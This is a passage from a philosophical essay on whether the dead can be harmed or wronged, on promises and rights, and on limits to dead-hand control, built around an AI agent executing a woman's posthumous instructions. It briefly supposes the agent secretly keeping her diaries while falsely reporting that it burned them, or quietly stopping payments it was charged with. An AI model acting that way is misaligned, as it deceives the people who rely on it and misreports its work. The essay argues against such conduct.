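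These proposals satisfy the existence requirement but raise a worse problem. If the abstract object is not Ruth, then an agent that pays for the scholarship benefits something other than its principal. If it is Ruth, we need to know how a woman could become an abstract object, and how anything could be good for her when she would have no thoughts or feelings. Scarre is also unimpressed by the idea that past things are as real as present ones, so that the dead still exist in some timeless sense. Dodos would exist in that sense too, and nobody thinks that dodos are badly off today.

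Harriet Baber took the remaining option, rejecting the existence requirement, and Frugé now prefers this too. The main argument of *Value after death* (Frugé 2022) uses the case of Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur on holiday on a remote island. Back home, Aggie's life's work starts to collapse. Funding disappears on Friday and contracts fall through over the weekend. A shark kills Aggie on Sunday, before any news arrives, and on Monday regulators ban the company's products. Frugé thinks that if the losses on Friday and Saturday were bad for Aggie, it is arbitrary to say that Monday's was not, since Aggie was equally unaware of all of them.

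The example is a serious challenge to people who accept that unfelt events can harm someone but insist that the person must exist to be harmed. It gives weaker support to the claim that the harm occurs on Monday. Pitcher and Feinberg can say that the whole collapse was bad for Aggie while Aggie was alive and wanted the business to succeed. Frugé thinks this answer is wrong about Monday's losses, but it at least avoids saying that harm occurs when there is no one to be harmed.

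Frugé tries to make harm after death less mysterious by comparing well-being to a work of art. A composer writes a rule that turns the temperatures of various cities over 500 years into notes, and the piece keeps growing after she dies. Frugé suggests that a person's well-being might also outlast them and change. But a piece of music does not have to be good *for* its composer, whereas well-being is always someone's, and the comparison does not explain how it could belong to a person who no longer exists.

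Pitcher and Feinberg's reply is the most successful of the four. It answers the dilemma without inventing new entities, but it requires accepting an odd claim about when people are well or badly off. A sceptic who wants a stronger argument than the missing-subject objection needs one about what harm is.

### Harm as a change in the victim

Scarre quotes Belshaw as saying that harm "seems to point to some description of your internal condition", which is worse than it was or would otherwise have been. Walter Glannon likewise requires a real change for the worse in someone's body or mind. By this standard, a burglar harms you by breaking your arm, and death harms you by ending everything about your internal condition that was worth having. Belshaw imagines that you spend years on a book that flops after your death but might have sold well. Your life is the same from the inside either way, so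 he thinks the flop does not harm you.

This requirement differs slightly from the experience requirement. Suppose a man catches a fatal disease and a bus kills him before he has any symptoms. The disease changed his internal condition without affecting his experience, so Belshaw could count it as a harm. In Ruth's case, though, the two requirements have much the same effect, because neither her brother's poverty nor the fate of her diaries changes her internal condition.

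Belshaw accepts that, apart from contrived cases, undiscovered betrayal and slander do not harm the living either. This is consistent, but it means his argument starts from a premise that Nagel has already asked readers to reject. Even Ott, who denies that we have any duties to the dead, grants Pitcher's point that you are harmed if your daughter dies in India without your knowledge, though nothing about you has changed. Scarre complains that Belshaw assumes a view of well-being on which only what is internal to a life counts. I think this is a fair complaint about the argument, but anyone who finds that view of well-being attractive can still hold Belshaw's position.

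Overvold shows that a sceptic can also be a desire theorist. He counted only desires for events that require the person to exist. Ruth's wish to learn the piano passes this test, but her wish for scholarship payments to be made does not, even if the first payment goes out while she is alive. The test therefore excludes much that happens during a person's life as well as what happens afterwards, which is a serious drawback.

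Concurrentism is a less drastic alternative. On this view, getting what you want is good for you only if you still want it when it happens. While Ruth is alive, she still wants her brother to have the money each time the agent pays him, so the payments can be good for her. The dead want nothing, so nothing that happens after she dies makes a difference to her. This is probably the neatest theory for someone who agrees with Nagel about the living and with the sceptic about the dead.

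The view still conflicts with some ordinary thoughts about kindness. Frugé discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Albert, a physicist who dies about a year short of solving the problem he spent his career on. His former student Joan finishes the work and says she did it "for Albert's sake". Dorsey thinks she benefited Albert. Overvold and the concurrentists must say that she honoured him, or carried on something he cared about, but did him no good.

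### Kultgen's argument from small harms

Kultgen sets aside the puzzles about time and argues that the view that people can be harmed after death has a consequence nobody should accept. The argument assumes that harm always lowers well-being, that harms add up, and that a life is not worth living if its total is far enough below zero. Kultgen then returns to Rosa, the contented woman whose only unfulfilled wish was a weak one that people should speak well of her. After her death, a cult denounces her every day.

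Suppose everything good in Rosa's life comes to a million units, and each denunciation takes away one unit. Daily denunciations will then cancel all the good in about 2,740 years. If the cult continues long enough after that, Rosa's life will not have been worth living, even though she enjoyed all of it. Kultgen calls this Posthumous Repugnancy, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, according to which a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with very good lives.

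Placing the harm in Rosa's lifetime does not help. If she was worse off from the moment she had the wish, her excellent life stopped being worth living the day she formed one mild preference about her reputation.

Kultgen gives two reasons why a defender of posthumous harm should not simply accept this conclusion. A man who has had a wonderful life and has only hours left could not reasonably fear that small events after his death will make that life not worth living. And if someone told Rosa at thirty about the cult, it would be absurd for her to end her life, giving up seventy happy years, to prevent the denunciations. Many philosophers accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, but they do so because every way of avoiding it means abandoning a principle that looks obviously true. Avoiding the conclusion here means abandoning only the claim that people can be harmed after they die, which was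 already controversial.

A defender might say instead that a wish can fail only once, so the first denunciation does all the harm. Kultgen answers with an example of two men whose partners deceive them. Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's has a passionate, years-long affair. Neither man finds out. If unfelt harm exists at all, Dwight surely suffers more of it, so repeated failures must add to the harm.

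Another defence is that no amount of posthumous harm can outweigh the good in a life. In the simplest version, every harm in life is worse than any harm after death. But then an endless series of the worst posthumous harms would matter less than a barely noticeable dip in a living person's happiness. Even if posthumous harm existed in theory, it would not matter in practice, and an executor could ignore a will to avoid the nuisance of signing a form.

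The remaining idea is that the harms shrink or reach a limit. If each denunciation did 99.9 per cent as much harm as the one before, Rosa's total loss could never exceed 1,000 times the harm of the first, however long the cult lasted. Kultgen sees no reason for the harms to shrink. He imagines a travelling salesperson whom an enemy secretly slanders in every new town for thirty years. The salesperson's wish for a good reputation stays the same, and so does the slander, so the hundredth slander seems as harmful as the first.

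I think the best answer is to measure the harm by how far the wish has failed instead of counting denunciations. Kultgen allows that wishes can fail to different degrees. But no wish can fail more than completely, and Rosa's was weak, so even its complete failure can harm her only slightly. Later denunciations do less harm because less of the wish is left to frustrate. Dwight is still worse off than Michael because Dwight's wish for a faithful partner failed much more thoroughly.

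There is also reason to think that everyone who believes in unfelt harm needs such a limit. Suppose that, instead of a cult lasting millennia, a million strangers denounce a living woman in a single week on a website she never visits. If unfelt harms simply add up, that week could make her excellent life not worth living. Kultgen concludes only that we should distrust our judgments about the dead, but adding up harms in this way also casts doubt on Nagel's judgment about the man with false friends. Anyone who keeps that judgment must limit how much unfelt harm can come from thwarting one weak wish, and can then apply the same limit to Rosa.

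Ott has a related worry about the number of the dead. In his example, Mrs White devoted her life to a small laundromat. After her death, her best customer, who knows nothing about her hopes, switches to a competitor nearer home, and the business fails. It is hard to believe that the customer has harmed Mrs White, and there is no obvious point at which her interest in the laundromat expires. Ott notes that executors have a procedure for closing an estate, but nobody has one for closing a dead person's interests, and billions of people have died. Defenders can reply that an interest gives us a reason but not always a duty, and that the customer's reason is too slight to matter. That reply is plausible for one laundromat but less reassuring for an agent that would have to compare thousands of slight reasons.

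### What a sceptic can say for obeying Ruth

Ruth is alive when her brother receives the money, so her death cannot be a reason to deny that the payments are good for her. Only sceptics such as Taylor and Belshaw, who require an effect on her experience or her internal condition, have to deny that they are.

For the other three instructions, a sceptic has to find reasons that concern living people, and these are often good reasons. Ott considers a woman who promised her friend Jane to read a poem at Jane's funeral. He thinks that Jane's death cancels the obligation, though reading the poem would still show an admirable attitude. If she had promised to look after Jane's children, she could not drop the commitment so easily, because the children would need care whether or not anyone had promised it. Ruth's scholarship is similar, because students benefit from it and some may have made plans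 around it. But these reasons no longer favour the scholarship once the money would help students more elsewhere.

The sceptic has reason to oppose the instruction about the grandson. If the grandson moves out and the agent stops his allowance, he loses money and Ruth gains nothing. A sceptic who cares about well-being should want the agent to keep paying him, unless doing so would make some other living person suffer.

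Taylor tries to give more weight to what the dead wanted. He distinguishes a harm *to* a person, which lowers their well-being, from a harm *for* them, which defeats something they valued for reasons other than their well-being. The end of the scholarship could be a harm for Ruth without being a harm to her. Olick suspects that there is no real difference between the two. In medicine, Taylor recommends recording what people want done with their bodies and following it unless there are good reasons not to. But such reasons are easy to find once nobody can appeal to posthumous harm, and Olick doubts that a dead person's refusal to donate organs would ever prevail if the organs could save lives.

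The diaries are the hardest case for a sceptic, since so little is at stake for the living. Ruth's family might be upset to learn that the agent had kept them, but that is a reason to burn them only if the family would find out. An agent that kept the diaries and told everyone it had burned them would spare the family's feelings just as well, and if Ruth's well-being ended with her life, the lie would not harm her.

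## The view that wishes bind through promises, rights and reliance

If Ruth's agent keeps her diaries and tells everyone it has burned them, most people will think it has done something wrong, even if they accept that Ruth is no worse off. Some philosophers agree, and explain the wrong without appealing to her well-being. The agent accepted a job and did not do it. The diaries also belonged to Ruth, so she had a right to decide what happened to them. And people considering similar instructions need to be able to rely on agents to follow them. A promise, a right and a useful practice are separate reasons to obey, and an agent could have one without the others.

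Partridge denied more thoroughly than most that the dead can be harmed, though he still thought it wrong to slander them or ignore their wills. He argued that nothing can alter a single moment of a completed life, and that even Feinberg's libelled man is unharmed if the libel never affects his life. He admitted that this sounds absurd, but suspected that it does so because we never quite believe the libel will have no effects, and because we confuse two points of view. From outside, we see that a good reputation is a good thing to have, and we assume that it must be good for the man himself even if it never affects his life.

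Partridge thinks the ability to look at one's own life from outside also explains why people make wills. Alfred Nobel could care about science, literature and peace for their own sake, and so want to fund prizes after his death without believing they would do him any good. If his family had overturned the will and spent his fortune on hospitals and orphanages, Nobel would have lost nothing, but Partridge thinks the family would have acted wrongly by breaking the kind of agreement that living people depend on.

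### Does a wrong need a living victim?

Heathwood points out that the missing-subject problem may apply to wrongs as well as harms. Someone who thinks the agent can harm Ruth in 2060 only if she still exists may also think it can violate her rights only if she still exists. According to Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It to Her*, critics who take this line have to say that the strong sense of duty many people feel towards the dead is a mistake, or that the duty is really to somebody else.

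Partridge's account fits the second description better than he suggests. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, explains that a duty can concern someone without being a duty *to* them. If you promise a neighbour that you will feed her cat, your duty concerns the cat, but you owe it to the neighbour. Partridge's duties likewise concern the dead but protect the living. If the agent fails Ruth, people who hope that someone will one day carry out their own wishes have the most reason to complain. Many people also want to say that the agent wrongs Ruth and that her friends can resent it on her behalf.

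They can borrow Pitcher and Feinberg's idea that the victim is the person who was once alive. The idea is easier to accept for wrongs than for harms. If a failure in 2060 harmed the living Ruth, then she was already worse off in 2026. Saying that it wronged her requires only that the agent acts wrongly in 2060 and that the person it wrongs is the woman who instructed it. Similarly, people can misquote Shakespeare today, although nothing has happened to him since he died in 1616. A sceptic can answer that people can be misquoted whether or not they have a claim against anyone, but can be wronged only if they have a claim that still holds. Whether Ruth has such a claim depends on where it came from.

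### Promises and accepted commissions

Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, describe a promise to a dying man. Frank has long wanted his wife, Emily, to make peace with their estranged daughter, and Emily has refused for forty years. At his bedside she says that she will sort things out and asks him to trust her. He thanks her and dies. If Emily then does nothing, she seems to have wronged Frank in particular.

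Some well-known theories of promising have trouble explaining why. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought a promiser invites someone to rely on her. But relying on people means making plans around what they will do, and Frank has no more plans to make. David Owens thinks a promiser gives someone else authority over her actions, but Frank will not be there to use it. According to Friedrich and Southwood, Emily invited Frank to trust her and he accepted. She showed him that she understood how much the matter meant to him and let him put his faith in her character. If she breaks the promise, she betrays that trust, whether or not he could ever have acted on it.

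The promise was about a time when Frank would be dead, so his death can hardly cancel it. This is a reply to the sceptic who says that Frank's trust ended when he died. It is also a problem for Ott, who thinks that Jane's death cancels her friend's promise to read a poem at her funeral, because the promise would then lapse before anyone could keep it.

Death does make promises harder to escape. Friedrich and Southwood note that usually only the person who received a promise can release the promiser, and that giving a warning or compensation is not enough to end the obligation. Frank can no longer release Emily, even if their daughter turns out to want nothing to do with Emily. Because nobody is left to cancel the obligation, defenders of such promises need to add that other people's needs can outweigh it.

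It is less clear that software can promise anything. On this account, trust is faith in someone's character. Friedrich and Southwood contrast it with the attitude of two prisoners who agree to help each other escape only because each needs the other. Either prisoner can end that arrangement by warning the other in time. If Ruth's agent has no character in this sense, she relies on it only as the prisoners rely on each other, and a warning after her death would be useless to her. The promise would then have to come from the company that operates the agent.

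People can also take on duties by accepting a role. Brink (2005), in *Do people have a moral obligation to comply with someone's last wishes?*, treats a promise and the job of executor as separate sources of obligation. Without either, he thinks, a person's obligation depends largely on the wish and on their relationship to whoever made it. So a nephew who merely hears that Ruth wanted her diaries burned may have little duty to burn them, while an executor who accepted the task has a clear one.

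### Rights that come from choices and rights that come from interests

Ruth might also have a right to be obeyed, whether or not anyone made a promise. Philosophers have two main theories of what it is to have a right, and these have different implications for the dead.

According to the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty. A lender has a right to repayment because she can insist on it or let the borrower off. The dead can do neither, so the theory implies that they have no rights. It implies the same about young children and people with severe dementia, which is why many philosophers reject it.

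A will theorist can still give weight to what Ruth did while she was alive. Her power to dispose of her property let her create rights for other living people. If she puts money in trust for her grandson, he can insist that the trustee pay him as long as he meets the condition. The diaries are more difficult, because destroying them gives nothing to anyone. Unless Ruth gave a friend the power to insist on their destruction, a will theorist will struggle to find anyone whose right the agent violates by keeping them.

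In Joseph Raz's version of the interest theory of rights, a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for putting someone else under a duty. Bowen argues that the dead can have such rights, relying on Parfit's point that death makes no difference to whether a failure that someone never feels is bad for them.

Cécile Fabre accepts the interest theory but rejects this conclusion. Her version of the experience requirement also counts making people's experience false as a way of affecting it. If Jill secretly betrays Jack while he is alive, his experience of his life no longer matches the life he has. Once he is dead, he has no experience for her to falsify. On Fabre's view, the agent could therefore violate Ruth's rights by secretly failing to pay her brother, but not by keeping her diaries after her death. Bowen replies that the main thing wrong is the lack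 of a real friendship, not the false experience, which is similar to Dees's reply about Nagel's false friends.

We are therefore back to asking whether unfelt and posthumous events can be bad for people. If the dead have no interests, they have no interest-based rights, so we cannot use such rights to explain the duty to Ruth without settling that dispute.

Matthew Kramer tries to avoid the difficulty by arguing that the dead can have legal rights for as long as they remain present in other people's lives, through memories, influence and the things they leave behind. Bowen objects that Shakespeare would then keep his rights for centuries longer than an ordinary person, and that someone who died without friends or family would have none. This objection is serious for AI agents, since people with nobody else to ask have the most reason to use one.

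### How the living benefit from obedience to the dead

The reliance argument does not require the dead to have either interests or rights. Partridge's version of it has roughly these steps:

1. Living people care about what will happen after they die, and they are better off now if they can be confident that others will carry out their instructions.
2. Their confidence is justified only if executors usually do what they agreed to do.
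3. The person who gave the instructions will never be able to check, and often nobody else will either.
4. So the confidence is justified only if executors do the job even when nobody can check.
5. Living people therefore have good reason to support a practice in which executors behave like this, and to do their own part in it.

The benefit comes before death. Ruth can stop worrying about her diaries and keep writing in them, instead of burning them early in case she dies suddenly. Other people can gain too. Partridge thinks Nobel might not have made a will if people in his day had routinely ignored wills, so society has the Nobel Prizes partly because it honoured the wishes of the dead.

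Dees finds explanations like this too indirect. He adds that anyone who really thought the dead had no interests should tell people to stop making plans for after their deaths, instead of maintaining institutions that encourage their illusions. But Nobel could want to advance science after his death without having any illusions, just as he might want to help a stranger abroad without expecting to benefit.

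Dees also gives a counterexample that is harder to answer. Tyrone was never enthusiastic about having children, but when he dies, his mother, who longs for a grandchild, orders the doctors to retrieve his sperm. Hardly anyone has thought about such a situation, so she upsets nobody's plans, yet she seems to wrong Tyrone. A defender could say that people do rely on a general rule against using their bodies without consent. Even so, the reliance argument works much better for instructions that people gave and counted on than for attitudes they never turned into instructions, and all four of Ruth's wishes are instructions.

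### The breach that nobody discovers

A breach that nobody ever discovers seems to defeat the reliance argument, because it does not reduce anyone's confidence in executors. Nobel's family could not have diverted a famous fortune without anyone noticing, but an agent could easily keep a box of notebooks secretly.

Defenders reply that the argument supports a general rule, which we should not apply to each act separately. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two executors, one that will burn the diaries whatever happens and one that will burn them unless it is sure nobody would discover the failure. Hardly anyone could discover it, so the second executor's exception would almost always apply. Ruth has no reason to appoint that executor, and neither does anyone else who understands how it makes decisions.

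Partridge makes a similar distinction between keeping a promise and deciding which attitudes a society should encourage. A legislator can ask what would make everyone's plans secure, but a son who made a deathbed promise should think only about what he owes his father. Partridge doubts that the son would be acting conscientiously if he kept his word only to protect his own will.

A critic can agree that Ruth should choose the first executor, but ask why that executor should still light the fire once she is dead and the house is empty. The rule-based reply explains why it is good to have executors who obey in secret, but this does not quite give one of them a reason to obey on this occasion. A promise does, because breaking it can betray a person's trust even if no one finds out. The two grounds therefore work best together, since the promise explains what is wrong with a single secret breach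 and the reliance argument explains why people should make and accept such promises at all.

The gap is also narrower for software than for a human executor. A person might cheat once in a lifetime and otherwise be reliable, but thousands of people may use copies of the same agent, and whatever leads one copy to keep Ruth's diaries is likely to affect the others in similar situations. Developers can also test an agent before anyone depends on it, so they may discover a tendency to cheat in secret.

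### Kafka and Brod

Kafka died on 3 June 1924, leaving three unfinished novels. His friend Max Brod then searched his desk and found two undated notes that Kafka had never sent. Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal* quotes the first, in which Kafka asks Brod to burn his notebooks, manuscripts, letters and sketches "unread and to the last page". Kafka also asked that people who would not hand over his letters at least promise to burn them. The Jewish Chronicle's *The battle over Kafka's last words* adds that the instructions exempted three or four works.

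According to an unsigned web article, *Kafka Asked Max Brod to Burn Everything. Max Brod Did Not*, Kafka had already made the request in person at least twice, and each time Brod had said he would not do it. The story presumably comes from Brod, who had an obvious interest in telling it. If it is true, Kafka left his papers to a man who had told him he would not carry out the request.

Brod's refusal to destroy Kafka's papers saved three novels that would otherwise have been lost. He published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* between 1925 and 1927, and the collected works in 1935. According to The Nation, he prepared the editions himself from often fragmentary manuscripts and wrote the first biography of Kafka. He packed most of the remaining papers into suitcases. The London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka* describes this as a compromise, which perhaps respected Kafka's wish not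 to have the material published but certainly not his wish to have it destroyed.

If Brod did refuse in advance, he broke no promise. On Friedrich and Southwood's account, a person who promises invites trust, and Brod did the opposite. Kafka's notes could not change this, because nobody can bind a friend by leaving a letter in a desk. Kafka could still have asked somebody else, or burned the papers himself, as he had apparently done with much of his earlier work.

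Kafka's rights are harder to set aside, because he owned the manuscripts and was entitled to burn every page. An interest theorist who believes that the dead have interests can say that Brod overrode a right, perhaps justifiably, given how much readers gained. A will theorist would say that Kafka's control ended when he died, and would ask which living person held it next. According to the biographer Reiner Stach, Kafka's father signed a contract allowing Brod to publish.

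Kafka had no good reason to rely on Brod to burn his papers. Brod's example could still lead other writers to destroy their papers early or choose executors who care less about literature. A rule that executors should burn private papers unless they are masterpieces would leave most people's plans undisturbed. But an executor would have to read the papers to apply it, and Kafka had asked Brod not to read his, just as Ruth asked her agent not to read hers.

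Brod's best defence is that he refused while Kafka could still make other arrangements. An agent that accepts Ruth's instruction and changes its mind after her death does not have this defence. If it is unwilling to burn the diaries, it should tell her while she can still burn them herself.

### Do people think the dead can be wronged?

Philosophers often assume that ordinary people find it easier to believe in wronging the dead than in harming them. Barbara Baum Levenbook writes that people generally resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less. Bowen's impression is that most people are surer that we can wrong the dead than that the dead can have rights, but he admits that his sample is the people around him. Little experimental evidence bears directly on the question.

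The closest study is Doyle and Gray's *How people perceive the minds of the dead* (2020). They asked 112 people in an online sample about a man who wanted his restaurant to stay traditional after he died, and whose son modernized the menu. Each participant read two versions, one in which the father was conscious when he died and one in which he was in a coma, and rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 2.87 for the conscious man and 2.53 for the man in a coma, so participants tended to disagree in both cases. Some of the statements were about whether the change was wrong or immoral, and others were about whether it harmed the father or made him suffer. Because Doyle and Gray combined all six into one score, their results cannot show whether people agree more readily that the change was wrong than that it harmed him. Changing a menu is also a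 fairly mild way of ignoring someone's wishes, and the son needed to earn a living.

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, tested something closer to harm. They asked 68 American students to rate how good the lives in short stories were, from 0 to 100. One story was about a scientist who dies famous for discovering a drug. The students rated his life 86.0 on average, but only 57.9 when the story added that the drug turned out after his death to cause birth defects. The average rating of a political prisoner's life rose from 24.6 to 46.1 when his country honoured him after he died.

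These large changes suggest that many people let later events count towards how good a life was. But the students also changed their ratings of how much happiness the lives contained, by about 13 points for the scientist and 9 for the prisoner, although nothing after death could have made either man happier or sadder. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general reaction to how the story ends. To find out whether people distinguish wrongs from harms, researchers would have to ask about each separately in the same case, preferably one with a broken promise that nobody discovers.

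### Obeying Ruth when nobody is watching

An agent that obeys only when someone is watching is useless for an unobserved wish. In the case of the diaries, even a successful agent leaves nothing for anyone to inspect, so she needs one that would act the same way whether or not anyone could find out.

All three grounds apply to the payments for Ruth's brother. Ruth is alive, so she can hold rights on either theory, and she can release the agent from its undertaking at any time. She asked only not to hear about the payments, so the agent does not have her permission to stop making them. Quietly stopping would wrong her, even if hedonists are right that she would be no worse off.

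The case for burning the diaries rests mainly on the promise, since no living person has a claim to their destruction. Ruth left the diaries intact because the agent or its operator had agreed to burn them, and secrecy would not excuse breaking that promise. So even someone who denies that people can be harmed after death has a reason to burn the diaries, which the sceptic's concern for the family's feelings could not provide.

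This view also gives the agent some reason to follow the scholarship's terms, even in years when spending the money differently would help students more. Ruth gave the money on those terms, and other donors will give less if they expect agents to improve on their instructions. But the reliance argument supports only as much obedience as living people need to plan with confidence. For example, Ruth might have given just as much if she had expected the scholarship to last a hundred years instead of forever.

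In the allowance case, the agent has promised to stop paying Ruth's grandson if he moves out, and he has no right to money that she gave only on a condition. Both are reasons for the agent to do as Ruth said. They do not show that the condition is fair to him, because he never promised to live in the house and had no say in what the agent agreed to.

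## The view that the dead should not govern the living

People who oppose dead-hand control think there should be limits on what anyone can arrange for after their death, because living people have to put up with the results. Nobody asked Ruth's grandson, for example, whether he wanted to live in the family house, and he can no longer argue with her about it. He may have to turn down a good job in another city to keep his allowance. Opponents can still accept that the dead have interests and that a broken promise wrongs them.

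People who hold this view have several complaints, which do not all apply to the same instructions. Money can stay tied to a purpose that no longer matters. The dead cannot learn that conditions have changed, and they bear none of the burdens their instructions create. Old wealth also gives the dead power over people who never consented to it.

### Gifts that outlast their purpose

In *Fondation*, a 1757 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, the economist Turgot, who later ran the royal finances, attacked the practice of setting money aside forever for a purpose the founder chose. He pointed out that Europe was still covered with leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared. He gave three reasons why such places survive. Some people make a living from them and defend them. Governments hesitate to dismantle an old institution or decide who should get its property. People also take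 a long time to notice that a foundation has become useless, and by then it may be doing harm.

He thought that founders often make mistakes from the start, because it takes great insight to foresee all the effects of a gift. Free food for the poor, he argued, had made poverty worse in Spain and parts of Italy by rewarding idleness. He relied only on travellers' observations, and few people would now accept the claim without much better evidence. The point about leper hospitals does not depend on this claim.

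Turgot would not have admired Ruth's scholarship. He wrote that paying for school places helps a few lucky pupils, who may lack the talent to benefit, so that for the nation it is "a drop of water spread on a vast sea". He preferred voluntary subscriptions like the one in Bayeux, where the inhabitants had joined together to find work for beggars who could work and to give alms to those who could not. Subscribers like these can see how their money is spent and can stop paying when the need ends.

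He concluded that governments may redirect or abolish old foundations, since public utility is the supreme law. This goes further than his examples support. If usefulness is all that matters, a government could take over Ruth's scholarship in its second year because it had found a slightly better use for the money. The leper hospitals support only the weaker claim that the living may redirect a gift once its purpose has gone.

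John Stuart Mill took a more moderate position in his essay "Endowments" (1869), published while Parliament was considering a bill to reform England's endowed schools. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* predicted that the essay would help the bill because Mill was so cautious about more drastic suggestions, such as those of the politician Robert Lowe.

### Whether one generation can bind another

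Thomas Jefferson objected to permanent gifts even when they were still useful, because he doubted that anyone had the right to make them. In a letter to James Madison from France in September 1789, he called it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and keep what it produces without owning it. The idea was already a cliché, as Sloan (1993) observes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, but Jefferson applied it with unusual precision.

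Jefferson wanted to know how long a nation's debts could bind its people, and assumed that they lapse once most of the adults who agreed to them have died. Using a French table of deaths, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 348,417 people over 21 at any time, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He argued that no debt, law or constitution binds anyone by right after that.

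To show why, Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry". The lenders would receive nothing for 19 years and then more than 12 per cent a year forever. People born later would be paying for a feast that ended before they could have a say in it. He thought the same principle allowed a nation to change the use of land that earlier owners had given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges.

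Under Jefferson's 19-year rule, Ruth's instructions would not stay binding for even a day after her death. A national debt stays binding for a while because most of the people who agreed to it are still alive, but Ruth alone gave her instructions, and three of them take effect only when she dies. Jefferson accepted this consequence. He held that land returns to society when its owner dies, and that heirs receive it only because society's laws give it to them.

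Jefferson's principle allows living legislators to enforce wills, and they usually have good reasons to do so. It implies only that they may also change the terms. An agent that accepted the principle could carry out all of Ruth's instructions for as long as the law supported them, but could not treat her wishes as a reason to resist a change in the law.

James Madison replied that the living inherit much more than bare earth. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his view that whatever earlier generations added to the land is "a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". He thought the living meet this charge by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. His argument fits Ruth's savings well, because she accumulated them herself. But the charge should be in proportion to the benefit. Her grandson may owe her gratitude for an allowance,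 but only a very large allowance would justify deciding where he lives for the rest of his life.

Jefferson's argument was also stronger when land was the main form of wealth. The law professors Hirsch and Wang (1992) explain in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* that one generation could then deprive later ones of any control over property, because land was limited. Each generation now produces new wealth and can decide what to do with it. A fund that pays for Ruth's scholarship takes little away from people who can earn and give away money of their own.

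### Orders from people who bear no costs

A living grandmother could attach the same condition to the same allowance, and most people would think her bossy at worst. Opponents of dead-hand control therefore need to explain what difference her death makes.

The English lawyer Arthur Hobhouse gave an answer in *The Dead Hand* (1880). Hirsch and Wang quote his complaint that landowners keep their power after death, when "the demands and the opinions of the living" can no longer influence them. If Ruth were alive, she would hear about the job offer and see her grandson's disappointment. She might lose his company if she insisted, and she could change her mind. Hirsch and Wang add that testators can be as unreasonable as they like because they will not be there to suffer for it.

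Ruth gave up money she could have spent on herself to make the gift. But the condition she added, which causes the trouble, required no further sacrifice from her.

Hobhouse did not want to ignore the dead altogether. He trusted a settlor's affection and judgment about the people and events the settlor knows, as distinct from those the settlor cannot know. Ruth knew her grandson, so by this standard her decision to support him deserves respect, but she could not know whether the house would still suit him at forty. Hobhouse also thought that people should manage their own concerns even when they are not the best judges of them, which counts against the condition from the first day.

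His complaint about influence also applies slightly to Ruth's brother. Because she has asked never to hear about the payments, she will not learn if the money is harming him. But she can cancel the arrangement whenever she likes, and he does not have to do anything to receive the money, so her choice not to know gives her no lasting power over him.

### The economic case and its limits

Hirsch and Wang think lawyers have concentrated too much on how long the dead should keep control and too little on what they control. A testator may restrict how people use property, how they invest it or who receives it. Occasionally a testator goes further and pays someone only if they behave in a certain way. Hirsch and Wang give the example of a trust that pays a man an income as long as he avoids alcohol, much like the grandson's allowance.

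Hirsch and Wang's economic argument compares what a restriction is worth to the testator with what it costs everybody else. Suppose that Ruth, while alive, would pay $3,000 to ensure that her grandson stays in the house for the first year after her death, and that staying will cost him $1,000. Judged by total wealth, the condition is worth having for that year. But she might pay only $200 for the fifteenth year, when staying might mean that he gives up a job that pays $20,000 more. The condition should end when another year would cost more than it was worth to her. Since the costs tend to rise and the value tends to fall, Hirsch and Wang doubt that a restriction on use should ever last forever.

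People can often bargain their way out of inefficient arrangements, but that is hard here. If the grandson offered Ruth money to drop the condition, he would only reduce the gift she wanted him to have, so she would have no reason to accept. He cannot bargain with her after her death, and people not yet born cannot bargain at all. Testators therefore tend to impose longer restrictions than they would if they had to negotiate.

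This is a good argument for having some limit, but we cannot use it to decide where the limit should be, because nobody can measure what a restriction will cost people who do not exist yet. Adding up money also treats Ruth's wish to control her grandson as a benefit like any other. Many opponents of dead-hand control would say that her wish should count for little, however much she would pay.

The argument also supports some kinds of lasting control. If money must stay in a trust, a trustee who can choose the investments can still respond to events, whereas an order to keep shares in a particular oil company forever will look foolish once nobody needs oil. Hirsch and Wang think such a trust could continue indefinitely without harming the beneficiaries as a group. So an agent might manage Ruth's scholarship fund for centuries without much economic harm, even if it would be wasteful to keep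 funding the same course at the same college.

Limits on control could also discourage people from working and saving, though economists disagree about how much. Hirsch and Wang cite a study of life insurance and annuities that found a strong desire to leave bequests, and a study of old people's savings that found no sign of one. Mill doubted that the hope of founding a family fortune in perpetuity made much difference, because he thought people able to make fortunes had enough reason to do so anyway.

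Another argument for limits is that they protect testators from their own mistakes, since people often forget how much the world will change. Hirsch and Wang reject this argument on the grounds that the dead cannot regret anything. Someone who believes in posthumous harm should take the argument more seriously. If Ruth's aim was to educate students, an agent that follows outdated terms fails her as well as the students.

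### An executor that keeps making decisions

Human executors have always limited dead-hand control by losing interest. Turgot described hospital staff who had grown used to suffering and handed out food and medicine mechanically. He thought inspectors would become just as lazy and need supervisors themselves. Adam Smith, whom Hirsch and Wang quote, believed that respect for a dead man's will wears off in a few years, and often in a few months. An AI agent need not get bored or forget Ruth, and could check where her grandson lives as carefully in the fortieth year as in the first.

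Catanzaro (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* that AI could create a new kind of perpetuity by combining large language models with the data companies collect about people to carry a person's intentions beyond death. He thinks such systems already give testators unprecedented control over property and heirs. He warns that, if unrestrained, they could lead to a "Necrocracy" in which owners cannot sell property, wealth becomes extremely concentrated and the dead rule the living permanently. Recent reforms loosened the old limits without anticipating these systems, so Catanzaro wants lawmakers to reconsider those reforms. He defends the rule against perpetuities, a common-law rule under which future interests in property must become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created.

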